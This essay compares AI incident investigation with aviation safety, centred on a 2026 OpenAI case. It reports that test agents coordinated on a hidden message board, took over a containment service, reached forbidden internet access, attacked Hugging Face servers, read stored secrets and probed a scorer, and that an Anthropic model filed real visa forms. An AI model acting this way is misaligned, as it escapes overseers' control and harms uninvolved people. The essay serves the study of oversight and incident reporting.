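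People can't realistically be expected to spot every problem in so much material. METR's three investigators had to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They had to delegate much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

If OpenAI staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should now pause the activity. *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, an article in the Russian news outlet The Insider, describes a new control system that stops a model within 35 seconds of a decision to do so. If the system itself fails, it blocks the models' work until it recovers. Pausing by default is a sounder design than the one that failed on Flight 447, because nobody has to understand the fault first.

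OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That may be true, but a tool had already raised an alert two weeks before the breach, and people let the tests continue. The 35 seconds start only once a person or another model has decided to intervene.

### The warnings before July

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew then | What they found out later |
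|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen an agent use the message board, and some forbidden internet access | Agents had been leaving each other messages since 12 May |
| 27 June | The cyber tests were causing suspicious network activity | Agents had gained administrator access to the shared service the day before |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of that service, and staff shut it down | The message board was a sign of wider coordination between agents |
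| 7 July | The known weaknesses had fixes, and cyber tests resumed | Agents reached the internet again the next day |
| 20 July | The company's own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | Probing of forbidden systems had increased during training |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI puts it more mildly, saying that, with hindsight, some signals could have led to an earlier response. The decision on 27 June is hard to judge fairly without knowing how many similar alerts had been false alarms.

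The decision to resume on 7 July looks worse, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over a service that was supposed to help contain them. It repaired the weaknesses they had used, but the agents still tended to look for such weaknesses, and they found another. Air France had made a similar mistake when it treated its airspeed failures as only a hardware problem.

OpenAI had less time to learn than the makers of the DC-10, who had almost 21 months between the Windsor and Paris accidents. The first recorded sighting of the message board was about six weeks before the attack.

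A good record in one setting can also mislead people about another. In its article about the long-running model, OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. It published the article on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to Hugging Face. The claim covered one model in monitored use, while the July attack came from tests without such monitoring, so the two don't conflict. But weeks of good behaviour under monitoring were poor evidence of what agents would do without it.

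Other companies have had warnings too. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. The harm was slight, but the problem recurred in August, whether or not anyone had noticed it in May.

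### Investigating independently

METR's investigation is the closest so far to an independent accident report on an AI model. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its response and the earlier incidents in training, and it could remove non-public information from the published report. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from cases noted in the text.

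METR admits to another pressure that NTSB investigators don't face. It knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and says this affected its judgement during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions.

The investigation was still useful. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers online, but METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly meant to learn how the scorer worked. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not stop agents that are looking for the scoring method.

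On the forum LessWrong, a reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to OpenAI's terms and asked for "NTSB-level access". METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and look for the root causes of the most serious ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would like independent researchers to carry out or at least review these investigations.

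The law does not yet require this. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that Californian officials judged the Hugging Face attack below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. In October the White House said developers must disclose incidents immediately and put a defence official in charge of designing a process for this, according to Hoefer.

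A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 18 November comes closer to the aviation model. It would create a board to investigate major cyber and AI incidents, with no power to regulate or assign liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. But the board would sit inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which in October helped publish voluntary practices for handling AI incidents, so unlike the NTSB, it might have to criticise its own agency's advice.

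### Differences that better procedures would not remove

**Capability changes between models.** A new airliner may fly further or burn less fuel, but it doesn't gain the ability to get around its safeguards, as a new AI model can. For example, the sandbox that contained OpenAI's earlier models failed to contain a more persistent one. Safeguards around a model can therefore become inadequate without changing, as the angle-of-attack sensor did on the 737 MAX. This risk recurs with every large gain in capability, so engineers can't treat it as an occasional oversight.

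**No settled theory establishes limits on a model's behaviour.** Engineers got the local stress in the Comet's cabin wrong, but the RAE could use established theory to decide what to measure afterwards. OpenAI has found patterns rather than a theory. The July test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. These findings are useful for designing the next test, but no equation predicts what a stronger model will do with an impossible task.

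**Copies of a model share faults and can combine them.** Three identical probes on an airliner can ice up together, and thousands of copies of a model can make the same mistake. Unlike faulty aircraft, the copies can also help each other. In July, about 1,200 of the agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the results.

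The copies did not all act alike, though. Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the board, and at least one agent that discovered the attack refused to take part. Different tasks and contexts may give agents some of the independence that identical hardware lacks, but nobody has shown how much.

**People attack AI models deliberately.** Engineers who calculate the failure rates in an aircraft's fault tree assume that nobody is searching for the worst combination of faults. Someone usually is doing that with a public AI model, so its failure rate in ordinary use may be a poor guide to the risk. Ansari assessed twenty ways of monitoring and controlling models in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

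**Harm from an AI failure can spread further than harm from an aircraft accident.** An aircraft accident normally harms the people aboard and those nearby. The July agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and used the accounts of people unconnected to the test. On 19 July, agents also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. A single fault could affect far more people than one airliner carries, although the July incident caused no known injuries.

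### How quickly companies can stop

AI companies can take a faulty model out of service more easily than airlines can a faulty aircraft. Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, which left hundreds of aircraft idle, whereas an AI company can switch a model off and go back to the previous one.

Companies have also been willing to delay a release. On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned update to its most advanced model. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent, but OpenAI was not satisfied that it would stay within what it was authorised to do. Tests found the problem before the public was exposed to it, as they had in the One-Eleven's stall trials, but this time without any deaths.

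OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models the week before, after agents accessed government websites without permission. It resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. On 30 November, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models and, as a precaution, postponed the early training of its next one by six weeks.

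These decisions are evidence that companies can delay despite competition. But the companies set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results themselves, and each could have decided otherwise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the setbacks had been costly, and he wants the law to require testing by governments or other outsiders.

Keeping a model inside the company doesn't eliminate the risk either, as Anthropic pointed out, and the July attack supports this. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), employees of both companies told reporters that some unreleased models are more capable and harder to control.

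Stopping a model can also take longer than those 35 seconds. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models behind the attack, but on 29 July they had to shut down another version they had since found running. Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. When OpenAI's long-running model posted its results publicly, the company soon closed the post, but other participants had seen the method and used it to set new records. A company can't switch off copies of a model that people have downloaded to their own computers.

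### Researchers on the comparison

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a growing body of work that applies the methods of safety-critical industries to advanced AI. Much of it concerns safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain introduced them for nuclear power in 1965. *Certified Safe* goes further and proposes FAA-style approval before release. Ansari draws more limited lessons from aviation's reporting systems and from those for drug side effects and financial transactions.

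*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes a public database of AI failures that is based partly on the aviation model and has the 737 MAX crashes as its third entry. McGregor also identified a weak point in the comparison, noting that aviation accidents share a well-defined operating context, while people can use AI in any context. A database of AI incidents therefore keeps receiving kinds of failure that its designers did not expect.

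Downer's argument raises a more serious objection. If airliners are reliable mainly because each design resembles its predecessors, copying aviation's tests and certificates without its slow pace of change would leave out the main source of that reliability. The July attack fits this objection fairly well, because OpenAI had tests, monitoring and a response team, but the model differed from earlier ones in the respect that mattered. The objection applies less to independent investigation and a rule to stop when in doubt, because neither depends on a long line of similar designs.

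Neely prefers insurance as a precedent. Insurers paid for ship inspections in the nineteenth century and for testing electrical equipment from 1894, long before governments wrote comparable rules, and he expects AI regulation to grow out of voluntary incident reports in the same way. But insurers need some idea of how often losses occur, which is difficult to estimate when the product changes every few weeks.

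Aviation's experience applies best to AI models with a fixed set of permitted actions. A learned model that performs one task in an aircraft has known inputs, a frozen design and an operating manual. An agent given a command line and a day to work has these only if its developer imposes them.
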